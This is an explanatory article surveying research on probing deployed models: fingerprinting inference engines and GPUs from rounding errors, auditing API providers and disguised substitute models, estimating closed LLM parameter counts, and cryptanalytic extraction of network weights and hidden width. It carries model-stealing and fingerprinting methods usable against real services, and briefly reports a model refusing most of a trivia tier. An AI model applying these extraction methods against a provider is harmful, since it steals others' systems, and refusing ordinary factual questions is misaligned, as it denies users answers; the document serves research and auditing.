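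### Rounding errors reveal the machine

The same model can run on different software and hardware. An inference engine is the program that receives requests and runs the model. It uses an attention backend, the code that computes how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. All of this runs on a GPU. Different engines, backends and GPUs in principle do the same mathematics, but their rounding errors differ.

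Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Engines, backends and GPUs divide up long sums in different ways. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculation whose exact result is 1. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

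Many such errors build up in a language model and can change the text when two tokens are almost equally likely. Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38% on one system, 50% on another and 56% on a third. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, the first system answers "No" and the third "Yes".

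They wrote four sets of prompts to bring out rounding errors at different stages of the computation:

| Task | Prompts | Stage | What the attacker records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a rare string in a text | 1,700 | Writing the answer token by token | Whether the string is right |
| Answer a yes-or-no question | 5,000 | Reading the prompt | Whether the answer is "yes" |
| Find a number in a long text | 150 | Reading a long prompt in pieces | Whether the number is right |
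| Repeat a sentence 100 times | 100 | Reusing stored intermediate results | The share of repetitions completed |

The reference systems are all 30 working combinations of four engines, six attention backends and three GPUs. The results for each system form a list of 6,950 numbers between 0 and 1. Three classifiers learn to predict the engine, the backend and the GPU from these lists. Each classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote.

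At temperature zero, the classifiers were right every time for each of the three small models that Wimbauer and colleagues tried. As few as 113 prompts were enough, and about ten were often enough to identify the engine alone. The task was easier than it sounds, because the test systems were the same 30 used in training and give much the same answers each time, so the classifiers mostly had to recognize patterns from training.

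Part of that pattern depends on the batch size, the number of requests that the engine processes together. A busy provider's batch size may not match any that the attacker trained on. When Wimbauer and colleagues tested an unfamiliar batch size, accuracy ranged from 68% for identifying the GPU that ran one model to 99% for identifying the engine that ran the same model.

Random sampling hides much of the signal. The table shows the average accuracy over the three models, with 50 answers to each prompt.

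| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25 | 100 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Attention backend | 17 | 100 | 71 | 58 | 46 |
| GPU | 33 | 100 | 78 | 59 | 58 |

These figures require reference answers collected at the right temperature. With the wrong one, accuracy fell to between 30% and 49%.

The attacker must also know the model and its system prompt, so this attack would normally follow one that identifies the model. The biggest limitation is that the attacker has to build every candidate system to collect reference answers. Anyone can do this for open-source engines with rented GPUs, but outsiders can't build the private systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Wimbauer and colleagues say that fingerprinting those may be impossible.

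Where the method works, an attacker can use it to learn which known security holes to try. Researchers have recently found critical holes in the popular engines vLLM and SGLang. A customer could also use the method to check that a provider runs the GPUs it advertises.

### Checking what a provider sells

Customers have more reason to worry about which model a provider serves. As Bruckner recounts, *Model Equality Testing* found that 11 of 31 commercial interfaces for Llama models gave answers that didn't match those of the original weights. Parikh's audit in October 2026 seems to contradict this, since 92 of 96 interfaces for 13 open models on OpenRouter gave answers closest to the model they claimed to serve.

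The two audits tested for different things. An equality test detects any difference from a reference, including a less precise version of the weights or an added system prompt. Parikh asked only which known model was the best match. When Parikh also compared each interface with other providers of the same model, 22 of the 96 interfaces differed, but 18 of those still matched the right model. So interfaces often differ, but few are clear cases of a different model.

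Parikh's four mismatches show how much work it takes to explain one:

- An interface for Llama 4 Maverick gave answers that matched Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 models. It also called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies. OpenRouter billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three messages, exactly what Gemma 4 costs, while other Maverick interfaces cost 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it served Meta's official release but didn't address the token counts. The interface later disappeared from OpenRouter.
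- An interface for Kimi K2.5 matched the older Kimi K2. Other providers' versions of K2.5 did the same once Parikh turned off their reasoning mode, so this was probably a difference in settings.
- The other two, for Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched different models in different runs. Parikh left them unresolved.

Billing records can also show that hidden text was added to a prompt. A one-line question to Grok 4.7 was billed as 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. From the second call on, most of Grok's input tokens came from a cache, so the same text evidently precedes every question. Parikh could not see what the text contains, or tell whether OpenRouter or the model's developer had added it.

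Parikh points out that similar answers do not prove that one model derives from another. Bruckner and Parikh both found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, answers almost exactly like an open Qwen3 model. Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5.

### Providers who prepare for the check

All these audits assume that the provider isn't trying to pass them. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) tests what happens when a provider fine-tunes a cheap model to imitate a better one on the kinds of questions auditors ask. In these tests, the provider knows the auditor's method and the type of questions, but not the exact questions.

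The table shows how often the cheap model passed as the better one, before and after this training. The middle test is a writing-style classifier similar to the one used by Sun and colleagues.

| Cheap model posing as better model | LLMmap | Style classifier | *Model Equality Testing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12 → 95 | 7 → 59 | 7 → 23 |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4 → 76 | 7 → 71 | 33 → 40 |
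| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 6 → 80 | 29 → 64 | 43 → 60 |
| Gemma 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0 → 0 | 1 → 95 | 0 → 33 |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 7B | 0 → 6 | 1 → 97 | 0 → 7 |

LLMmap is easy to fool with a fake from the same model family and hard to fool with one from another family, while the reverse is true of the style classifier. An auditor who used both tests would have caught most of the fakes from another family, though a provider can train a fake to evade several tests at once.

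*Model Equality Testing* performed best. Its percentages differ by multiples of 3.3 points, which suggests only about 30 trials per figure, so the rise from 33% to 40% could be due to chance. Genuine models passed the test at least 87% of the time, and an auditor who repeated it with fresh questions should be able to distinguish most of the fakes from genuine models.

The disguised models were no better at ordinary tasks than before. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the disguised Gemma 2B scored 38%, compared with 59% for the model it imitated, so a customer who paid for the larger model would get less accurate answers. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simplified analysis of a single layer, which shows that a small adjustment can make a weak model match a strong one on a narrow range of questions but not on every input. They tested only small models, with at most 14 billion weights,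 so it is unclear how well the disguise would work for the models that providers charge most for.

This suggests that auditors should vary their questions widely. Bruckner argues that a provider cannot prepare for every rewording of "name a random colour" without essentially running the real model. Parikh proposes keeping some questions secret and changing them regularly. Neither has tested these ideas against a provider who trains a model to pass the audit.

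## Estimating the size of a closed language model

An auditor who confirms that an interface serves the real GPT-5.5 still doesn't know the model's size, or number of parameters (mostly weights), because OpenAI does not publish it. Outsiders have usually estimated size from a service's price and speed, which also depend on the provider's hardware and software. Two 2026 papers instead estimate size from the model's answers.

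Both methods use the metamodel idea, but with regression (predicting a number) instead of classification. A researcher sends the same questions to many open models of known size, fits a curve relating their answers to their size, and uses it to estimate the closed model's size from its answers. Kennen sorted digit classifiers into eight size ranges and could not report a size outside them. A fitted curve can extend past the largest reference model, though the relationship may not hold there. Both methods need only the model's text output, whereas attacks that compute the width of a layer need logits.

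### Facts that a model has to store

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its knowledge of obscure facts. Better training can improve a model's reasoning without adding parameters, but a model can't deduce the year in which a small museum opened, so it has to store it. Li estimates that such a year holds about nine bits of information, since there are roughly 500 plausible years, and cites estimates that language models store 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. At two bits per parameter, a billion such facts would need at least 4.5 billion parameters.

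No quiz can test a billion facts, though. Li's has 1,400 questions, and at nine bits each, the answers would fit in about 6,300 parameters. Judging by the storage limit alone, a model that answers them all could be almost any size. The method also has to assume that the questions are a fair sample of what models learn from the web. Larger models tend to correctly answer questions about facts that fewer web pages mention, so the obscurity of the facts a model gets right should indicate its size.

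Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 each using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong.

| Tier | Smallest landmark that answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
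| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | In what year was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | In what year was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | In what year was the town of Eliot in Maine founded? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unknown) | In what year was Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
| 7 | None | In what country is the mountain Tadekho Hill? |

Another language model marks the answers, and a model's score is its average over the seven tiers. In the middle tiers, accuracy climbs from near zero to near 100% along an S-shaped curve as models grow. Each tier's curve climbs at a different size, so the average comes close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Li fitted this line to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

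A = 0.159 log₁₀ N + 0.242

Here A is the score, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. The line explains 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Li also left out each model in turn and estimated its size from a line fitted to the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% prediction interval extends from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2.

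### From a score to an interval

Suppose a closed model scores 60%. Rearranging the formula gives log₁₀ N = (0.60 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 2.25, so N is about 179 billion. Dividing and multiplying this estimate by 3.2 gives an interval from 56 billion to about 570 billion. A score five percentage points higher would double the estimate.

The estimate can be badly wrong for a real model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its score of 60.1% with reasoning mode off corresponds to 181 billion parameters on the line, about a ninth of its true size. Its score of 77.3% with reasoning on gives a much better estimate of 2.2 trillion.

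Li excluded some open models from the fit because they refused too many questions or because later training had damaged their recall. Nobody can tell in advance whether a closed model has either problem. Li's full results cover 100 open models of known size, and 14 of the estimates are wrong by more than a factor of 3.2. The worst misses are far outside the interval. MiniMax M1, for example, has 456 billion parameters, but Li's estimate is 16 billion.

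### Experts and refusals

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for one token. A fact could be stored in any expert, so a model's knowledge should depend on its total count. Across the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's data, total parameters predicted knowledge better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41).

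The difference in fit between total and active parameters may be smaller than the R² values suggest. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) point out in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers R². In the first version of Li's paper, the median error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones.

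Refusals cause a bigger problem because Li scores a refusal as zero, like a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and refused 15% of the questions in tier 5. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1% and refused 85% of them. On the line, this gap would correspond to a 22-fold difference in size. Li suspects that the newer model could still answer many of the questions correctly, and therefore treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

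Other influences can push an estimate above a model's true size, so the estimates are not guaranteed minimums. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, has 284 billion parameters, but its estimate is 1.5 trillion, and even the bottom of its interval is about 480 billion.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Its scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer to discourage guessing. Sturb and LawrenceC checked the code and found that it replaced negative tier scores with zero, although the paper said it did not. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and so flattened the line relating score to size. On a flatter line, the same lead in score corresponds to a larger difference in size.

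They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They stressed that this estimate was unreliable too. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and conceded that "it cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

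The revised paper, the source of the formula above, removes the penalty and 89 ambiguous questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Removing the penalty is a sensible simplification, but the data from open models don't establish that it is the right choice. A penalty of half a point, with negative tier scores allowed, fits those data almost equally well (R² = 0.905 instead of 0.910) and gives an estimate of 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. The published interval doesn't include this uncertainty about the scoring rule. The choice of rule also affects comparisons between companies' models. With a penalty of two points and no negative tier scores, the estimate for GPT-4.1, which rarely refuses, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which often refuses, rises from 538 billion to 1.5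 trillion.

### Completing famous texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measures how well a model has memorised texts that almost every developer's training data should include, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The model receives a few consecutive words and has to give the next one. The method doesn't use obscure facts or marking rules.

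Nikolić tests a model on fragments of 37 famous texts, using six fragment lengths from 4 to 24 words. The model completes 100 fragments for each text and length, and the share it gets right is one accuracy figure. A second figure is that share minus the model's accuracy on four obscure texts, to separate memorisation from general skill at predicting words. The resulting "accuracy profile" has 37 × 6 × 2 = 444 numbers. Nikolić sends each fragment with five differently worded instructions, so a profile takes 123,000 queries.

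Principal component analysis then reduces each profile to a single number, z. It finds the weighted sum of the 444 figures that varies most from model to model. The procedure does not use the models' sizes, so z reflects size only if size is the main reason the profiles differ. For 19 dense open models (models without experts), it does seem to be. Nikolić fitted

θ = A exp(Bz), with A = 41.18 and B = 0.62

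where θ is the number of parameters in billions. Each increase of 1 in z multiplies the estimated size by about 1.86. R² was 0.95, and when Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. Half the estimate therefore serves as a lower bound.

A second method compares two models directly. For each of the 37 texts, it averages the difference in their accuracy over the six lengths. If neither model were better, each average would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The test flips the signs in different combinations and counts how often the total is at least as large as the real one. If there were only five texts and the first model were ahead on all of them, one of the 32 combinations (3.1%) would give such a total. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so we would conclude that the first model is better.

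A blocked permutation test gives all six lengths of a text the same sign because they are not independent. A model trained on many copies of *Hamlet*, for example, will probably do well on fragments of every length. The test's 5% threshold limits false conclusions about accuracy, not about size. In comparisons among the 19 dense models, 91% of its findings that one model was larger were correct, and it detected 87% of the actual size differences.

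The final lower bound for a model is either half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model it beats in the pairwise test, whichever is higher. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the curve's estimate is 144 billion parameters, and half of that is 72 billion. The largest dense model it beats has 104 billion parameters, so its lower bound is 104 billion.

Nikolić tested the bounds on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, and 15 of the bounds held. They ranged from 11% to 86% of the listed size. Nikolić reports that all 16 held, but the 86% case, WizardLM-2 8x22B, is a failure. Nikolić lists the model at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 × 22, and gives it a bound of 151 billion. But it is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which has only 141 billion parameters because the experts share some layers.

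### Testing the assumptions

Nikolić assumes that all developers' training data contain the famous texts to a similar extent. As evidence, the paper shows that models largely agree on which of these texts are easiest to complete. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.91 for the famous texts, where 1 means the same order, and 0.43 for the four obscure texts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model trained on twice as many copies of every text could produce the same order, and a ranking of only four texts is very noisy.

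Both methods also assume that size matters more than differences in training. Li's best evidence is that newer open models score hardly higher on obscure facts than older ones of the same size. The gain is 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed this result for the first version of the paper. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about two points a month at a given size, so a curve based on those scores would soon be out of date.

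A slow drift could still matter. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Li's monthly gain is 0.33 points. At that rate, models would gain 8 points in two years without growing, and the size estimated from the line would triple.

Later training can also affect the two methods differently. Hermes 3 and Hermes 4 are further-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B. Li's line puts them at 22 and 58 billion parameters, while Nikolić's estimates are within a factor of two of 405 billion. Nikolić's test was easier than it sounds, though, because the fit used to estimate each Hermes model still included the other.

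Nikolić explicitly assumes that providers don't try to hide a model's size. A provider could train a model not to complete famous texts, perhaps for copyright reasons, which would lower the bound. Giving the model a search engine could raise Li's score. Neither paper tests a provider that distorts the size estimate on purpose.

The largest closed models may also lie beyond the range where either curve has much data. At the top of its range, Li's data has only two sizes, 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 is almost three times the larger one. Nikolić's largest dense model has 405 billion parameters, so no pairwise comparison can give a bound above that.

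### What the methods give for closed models

The table shows Li's 90% intervals and Nikolić's lower bounds for some well-known closed models. Where Li tested a model with and without its reasoning mode, the interval comes from the higher score. A dash means the paper gives no estimate.

| Model | Li, 90% interval | Nikolić, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5–15.1 trillion | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.1–11.2 trillion | – |
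| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9–9.6 trillion | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7–6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| Grok 4 | 0.6–6.3 trillion | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5–5.1 trillion | 433 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3–3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2–2.5 trillion | 405 billion |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 405 billion |

Li left out the Gemini 3 models because Gemini 3.1 Pro helped to define tier 6, which inflates its score and those of related models. Nikolić's 21 bounds range from 2 billion parameters for GPT-5.4 nano to 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6.

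The intervals and bounds are compatible, but the underlying estimates are far apart. For GPT-4.1, Li's line gives 2.2 trillion parameters and Nikolić's curve gives 122 billion. The two methods also give opposite orderings of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 by size.

The bounds for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 come from the pairwise test, which can only return the size of one of the reference models. All three are 111 billion parameters, the size of Cohere's Command A. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has the same bound but 1 trillion parameters, so the matching bounds don't support Nikolić's suggestion that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger.

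### Sizes that developers have disclosed

A few models that these papers treat as closed have known sizes. Alibaba Cloud sells Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion total parameters, under the name Qwen3.6-Flash. Nikolić's bound for it was exactly 35 billion. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* identifies the earlier Flash model as another 35-billion-parameter model, for which Nikolić's bound was 27 billion.

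Li's line also works reasonably well for Alibaba's models. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 54.8%, which gives an interval of about 26 to 270 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 66.3%, which gives an estimate of about 440 billion, and Alibaba's Qwen team describes it as the hosted version of a model with 397 billion. These are not independent tests, because Li's open models include the same two networks under their open names.

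The Grok models provide a better test. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. Li's intervals for both models include that figure. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, lists Grok 4 at 1.7 trillion. Musk is in a better position to know, but Li's interval for Grok 4 is wide enough to contain both figures.

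## How recovering weights differs from predicting attributes

Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 depends on the assumption that the model resembles the open models used to fit the line. Every metamodel relies on a similar assumption. But an attacker who recovers weights usually needs no other models, because they can treat each of the victim's answers as an equation whose unknowns are the victim's weights, and solve for them. They can also compute a few attributes this way instead of predicting them.

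### Three queries for three unknowns

A logistic regression with two inputs outputs the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ are secret, and so is the bias b, a constant that the model adds. The attacker can undo the outer formula and recover z by computing ln(p / (1 − p)). Each query then gives a simple equation, as in this invented example.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
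|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The bias is 0.5, so w₁ is 2 and w₂ is −1. The attacker now has the whole model and no longer needs to pay for queries.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to logistic regressions trained on public datasets. Recovering a model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, which averaged 41 and reached 113 at most. The recovered models gave the same probabilities as the originals to within a billionth. When the interface returned only labels, an older method needed about 2,050 queries on average.

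The weights of a neural network are harder to recover because the equations are not linear and cannot be solved with a formula. For a small network with 2,225 unknowns, Tramèr and colleagues searched for weights that fitted 11,125 of its answers. The resulting network agreed with the original on 99.96% of test records, but such a search is not guaranteed to find the true weights.

The attacker also has to know what kind of model to solve for. If they don't, they can guess, solve for the weights under that guess, and compare the recovered model's predictions with answers they kept out of the calculation. A wrong guess should produce mismatches, and the attacker can reuse the same answers to test every guess. Tramèr and colleagues call this "extract-and-test". They used it to fill gaps in the documentation of Amazon's prediction service, and concluded that the service used softmax regression,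 a version of logistic regression for several classes. This method infers attributes without a metamodel.

### Computing a hyperparameter

Once the weights are available, an attacker can sometimes calculate a hyperparameter from them. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, did this for training methods that minimise

L(w) + λR(w)

where L is the error on the training data, R is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty helps to prevent overfitting. Like other hyperparameters, a good λ can take many training runs to find.

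At the minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero:

∇L(w) + λ∇R(w) = 0

Someone who has the training data and the weights can compute both gradients, which leaves λ as the only unknown. Each weight gives one equation for λ, and there are usually far more equations than necessary, so Wang and Gong choose the λ that best fits them all.

Suppose a model predicts y as wx and is trained on two examples, (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 4). Without a penalty, training would give w = 2, but the attacker sees w = 1. In ridge regression, where L is the sum of squared errors and R is w², the condition becomes Σ x(wx − y) + λw = 0. At w = 1, the sum is 1 × (1 − 2) + 2 × (2 − 4) = −5, so λ must be 5.

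Wang and Gong assume that the attacker has the training data because they had in mind a customer who uploads data to a service that chooses λ by a secret procedure. The customer could upload a small sample, compute λ from the resulting model, and reuse that λ to train on the full dataset at lower cost. For several types of regression, the computed λ was within 0.01% of the true value. If the service also hides the weights, the customer can first recover them by solving equations.

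The method works best when training has reached a minimum, and its error grows with the distance from that minimum. The equation contains only what training minimises, so the method cannot reveal the optimiser or the batch size, which affect how training approaches the minimum. Kennen-io, by contrast, could usually identify a digit classifier's optimiser.

### Bends reveal neurons

A ReLU network is linear except at bends where a neuron (a single unit of a layer) switches on or off, so exact equation solving can work for deeper networks too. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used these bends to recover weights. Six years later, Liu and colleagues used them to find the architecture of convolutional networks.

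Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 4) and the output layer multiplies the result by 3. The neuron outputs zero on one side of the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 4. On the other side, it adds 6 to the output's slope along x₁ and subtracts 3 from its slope along x₂. An attacker who crosses the line sees the slopes change by exactly these amounts, because the other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides.

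The ratio of 6 to −3 shows that the neuron's weights are in the ratio of 2 to −1. The position of the bend gives the bias. If the attacker crosses the line at (2, 0), then 2 × 2 − 0 + b must be zero, so b is −4.

The jump doesn't show which side of the line the neuron is active on. A neuron that computes ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 4) is active on the opposite side but produces the same jump. The attacker therefore has to work out the sign of each neuron's weights separately.

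After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its output for any input. They can then attack the rest of the network as a smaller model, and repeat this layer by layer. Earlier neurons bend the boundaries of deeper neurons in the input space, but each boundary is straight when plotted against the outputs of the layer just before it.

Carlini and colleagues recovered a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using 3 million queries. The recovered network's outputs differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003. Kennen-o needed only 100 queries for networks of similar size, but it predicted a dozen attributes rather than recovering the weights.

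The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any numbers as input, and sees the raw output. It also assumes that the victim model computes with 64-bit numbers and uses only ReLU. Carlini and colleagues considered only the restriction to ReLU (or similar functions made of straight pieces) fundamental.

### What no query can settle

Some changes to a network's weights leave every output unchanged, so no attack can tell from outputs alone which of these equivalent sets of weights the network uses. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of such changes for ReLU networks.

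The attacker can't learn the order of the neurons in a hidden layer, because swapping two neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights makes no difference to the next layer, which adds up their contributions. A layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion possible orders.

The scale of each neuron is also arbitrary. In the earlier example, 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 4) equals 1 × ReLU(6x₁ − 3x₂ − 12) for every input. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes nothing. In matrix form, both changes together are

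W_i → PDW_i, b_i → PDb_i, W_{i+1} → W_{i+1}D⁻¹P⁻¹

where W_i and b_i are the weights and biases of layer i, D is a diagonal matrix of positive scaling factors, and P is a permutation matrix, which only reorders the neurons.

These ambiguities don't stop the recovered model from working, but they would matter to an attacker who wanted to feed its weights to a metamodel. The linear models in *Model Zoos*, which predicted attributes from weights, worked very well only for networks that had started from the same random seed. Recovered neurons come in an arbitrary order and at an arbitrary scale, so the attacker would first have to bring them into a standard form.

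### From logits to hard labels

The 2020 attack found the signs by trying combinations, which can take exponential time. A layer of 16 neurons has 65,536 combinations of signs, and a layer of 64 has about 18 billion billion. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a way to find the signs in polynomial time when the victim returns raw outputs, so the work grows like a fixed power of the number of neurons instead of doubling with each additional one.

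Most classifiers don't return raw outputs, though. With hard labels, the attacker cannot measure a slope at all, only see where the answer changes from "dog" to "car". But this decision boundary is where two logits are equal, so it is flat within each linear region and bends wherever a neuron switches. The attack follows the boundary to find these bends:

1. The attacker finds two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until they reach the boundary.
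2. They move along the boundary until it bends, and measure its direction on both sides of the bend.
3. After collecting many bends, they work out which ones belong to the same neuron. Together, these give the neuron's weights up to sign.
4. They determine the signs and continue with the next layer.

Chen, Dong and colleagues published the first such attack in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024). It took several hours on a network with 100,000 weights, but it needs exponential time in general. In 2025, Carlini and others presented a hard-label attack that they argued runs in polynomial time.

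Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a gap in that argument. Some neurons in trained networks are active for practically every input, so they almost never produce a bend. In deeper networks, an attacker may need exponentially many queries to see such a neuron switch. Leaving it out isn't an option, because it affects everything after it. (A neuron that is always inactive does no harm, since it contributes nothing.)

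Their solution relies on ReLU leaving positive numbers unchanged. If a neuron always outputs 2x + 10 and its outgoing weight is 3, it adds 6x + 30 to the next layer. The attacker can measure that combined contribution from the next layer's bends without separating the two layers. The recovered network may not have the victim's exact weights, but it gives the same answers as long as the neuron stays active.

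### A complete attack on trained networks

Until recently, demonstrations of hard-label recovery on deep trained networks still relied on access to the victim's internals for some steps. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole attack through queries. Their main advance was a way to find the signs without extra queries. On the active side of a bend, the neuron's weights contribute to the boundary's direction, so the direction tends to be more closely related to those weights there. Comparing the two sides at about 50 bends is usually enough to identify the active one.

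The victims had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and were trained to classify either MNIST digits or the small pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. The last column gives the share of 100,000 random inputs for which the recovered network and the victim gave the same label.

| Training images | Hidden layers | Queries | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
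| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The inputs in this test were random noise, not images of digits or clothes. The attack skipped neurons that were active for at most 1% of these inputs, which left out three neurons in the six-layer MNIST network and one in the six-layer Fashion-MNIST network. Those neurons could be active more often on real images, and the agreement figures would not reflect this. Small numerical errors probably explain the lowest figure, since the attack recovered every neuron in that network.

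These networks have only about 14,000 weights each, fewer than the smallest network in the kennen collection. Even so, at 10,000 queries a second, the attack would take about six days on a network with four hidden layers and about four months on one with six. Tramèr and colleagues reported in 2016 that Google charged at least 50 cents per thousand queries to a customer's model. At that price, the queries would cost about $2.7 million for the four-layer network and $53 million for the six-layer one.

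Parts of the attack already work on larger networks. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) recovered all 512 signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. However, it assumed that the attacker already had the earlier layers and the unsigned weights, and it computed the directions of the boundary from the victim's own parameters. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang et al., 2026) recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, from about 2 billion hard labels.

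Low numerical precision is another obstacle, because the attacker has to see the effects of very small changes to the input, and coarse arithmetic rounds those effects away. In 16-bit arithmetic, the next number after 1 is about 1.001. Abad and colleagues improved the estimates, particularly for 32-bit networks, by using all of a network's outputs rather than just one. But *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules out the existing polynomial-time attacks for the networks it targets, which are larger convolutional networks that use 16-bit arithmetic.

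### The width of a language model

Language models make weight recovery harder. Their input consists of tokens, so an attacker can't change it by a tiny amount, and many use smooth activation functions, which have no bends. But their last layer is purely linear. It turns h internal numbers, where h is the model's hidden width, into a logit for each token in the vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) shows how to compute h exactly.

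Imagine a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of 2. For internal numbers (u, v), its last layer outputs the logits (u, v, u + v, u − v). Three prompts give these answers:

| Prompt | Internal numbers (hidden) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 3) |

The attacker sees only the last column. The logits for C equal those for B minus those for A, so the third answer adds no information. Further prompts wouldn't add any either, because every answer is computed from the same two internal numbers. The rank of the table of logits is the smallest number of answers that can be combined to produce all the others, which here is 2.

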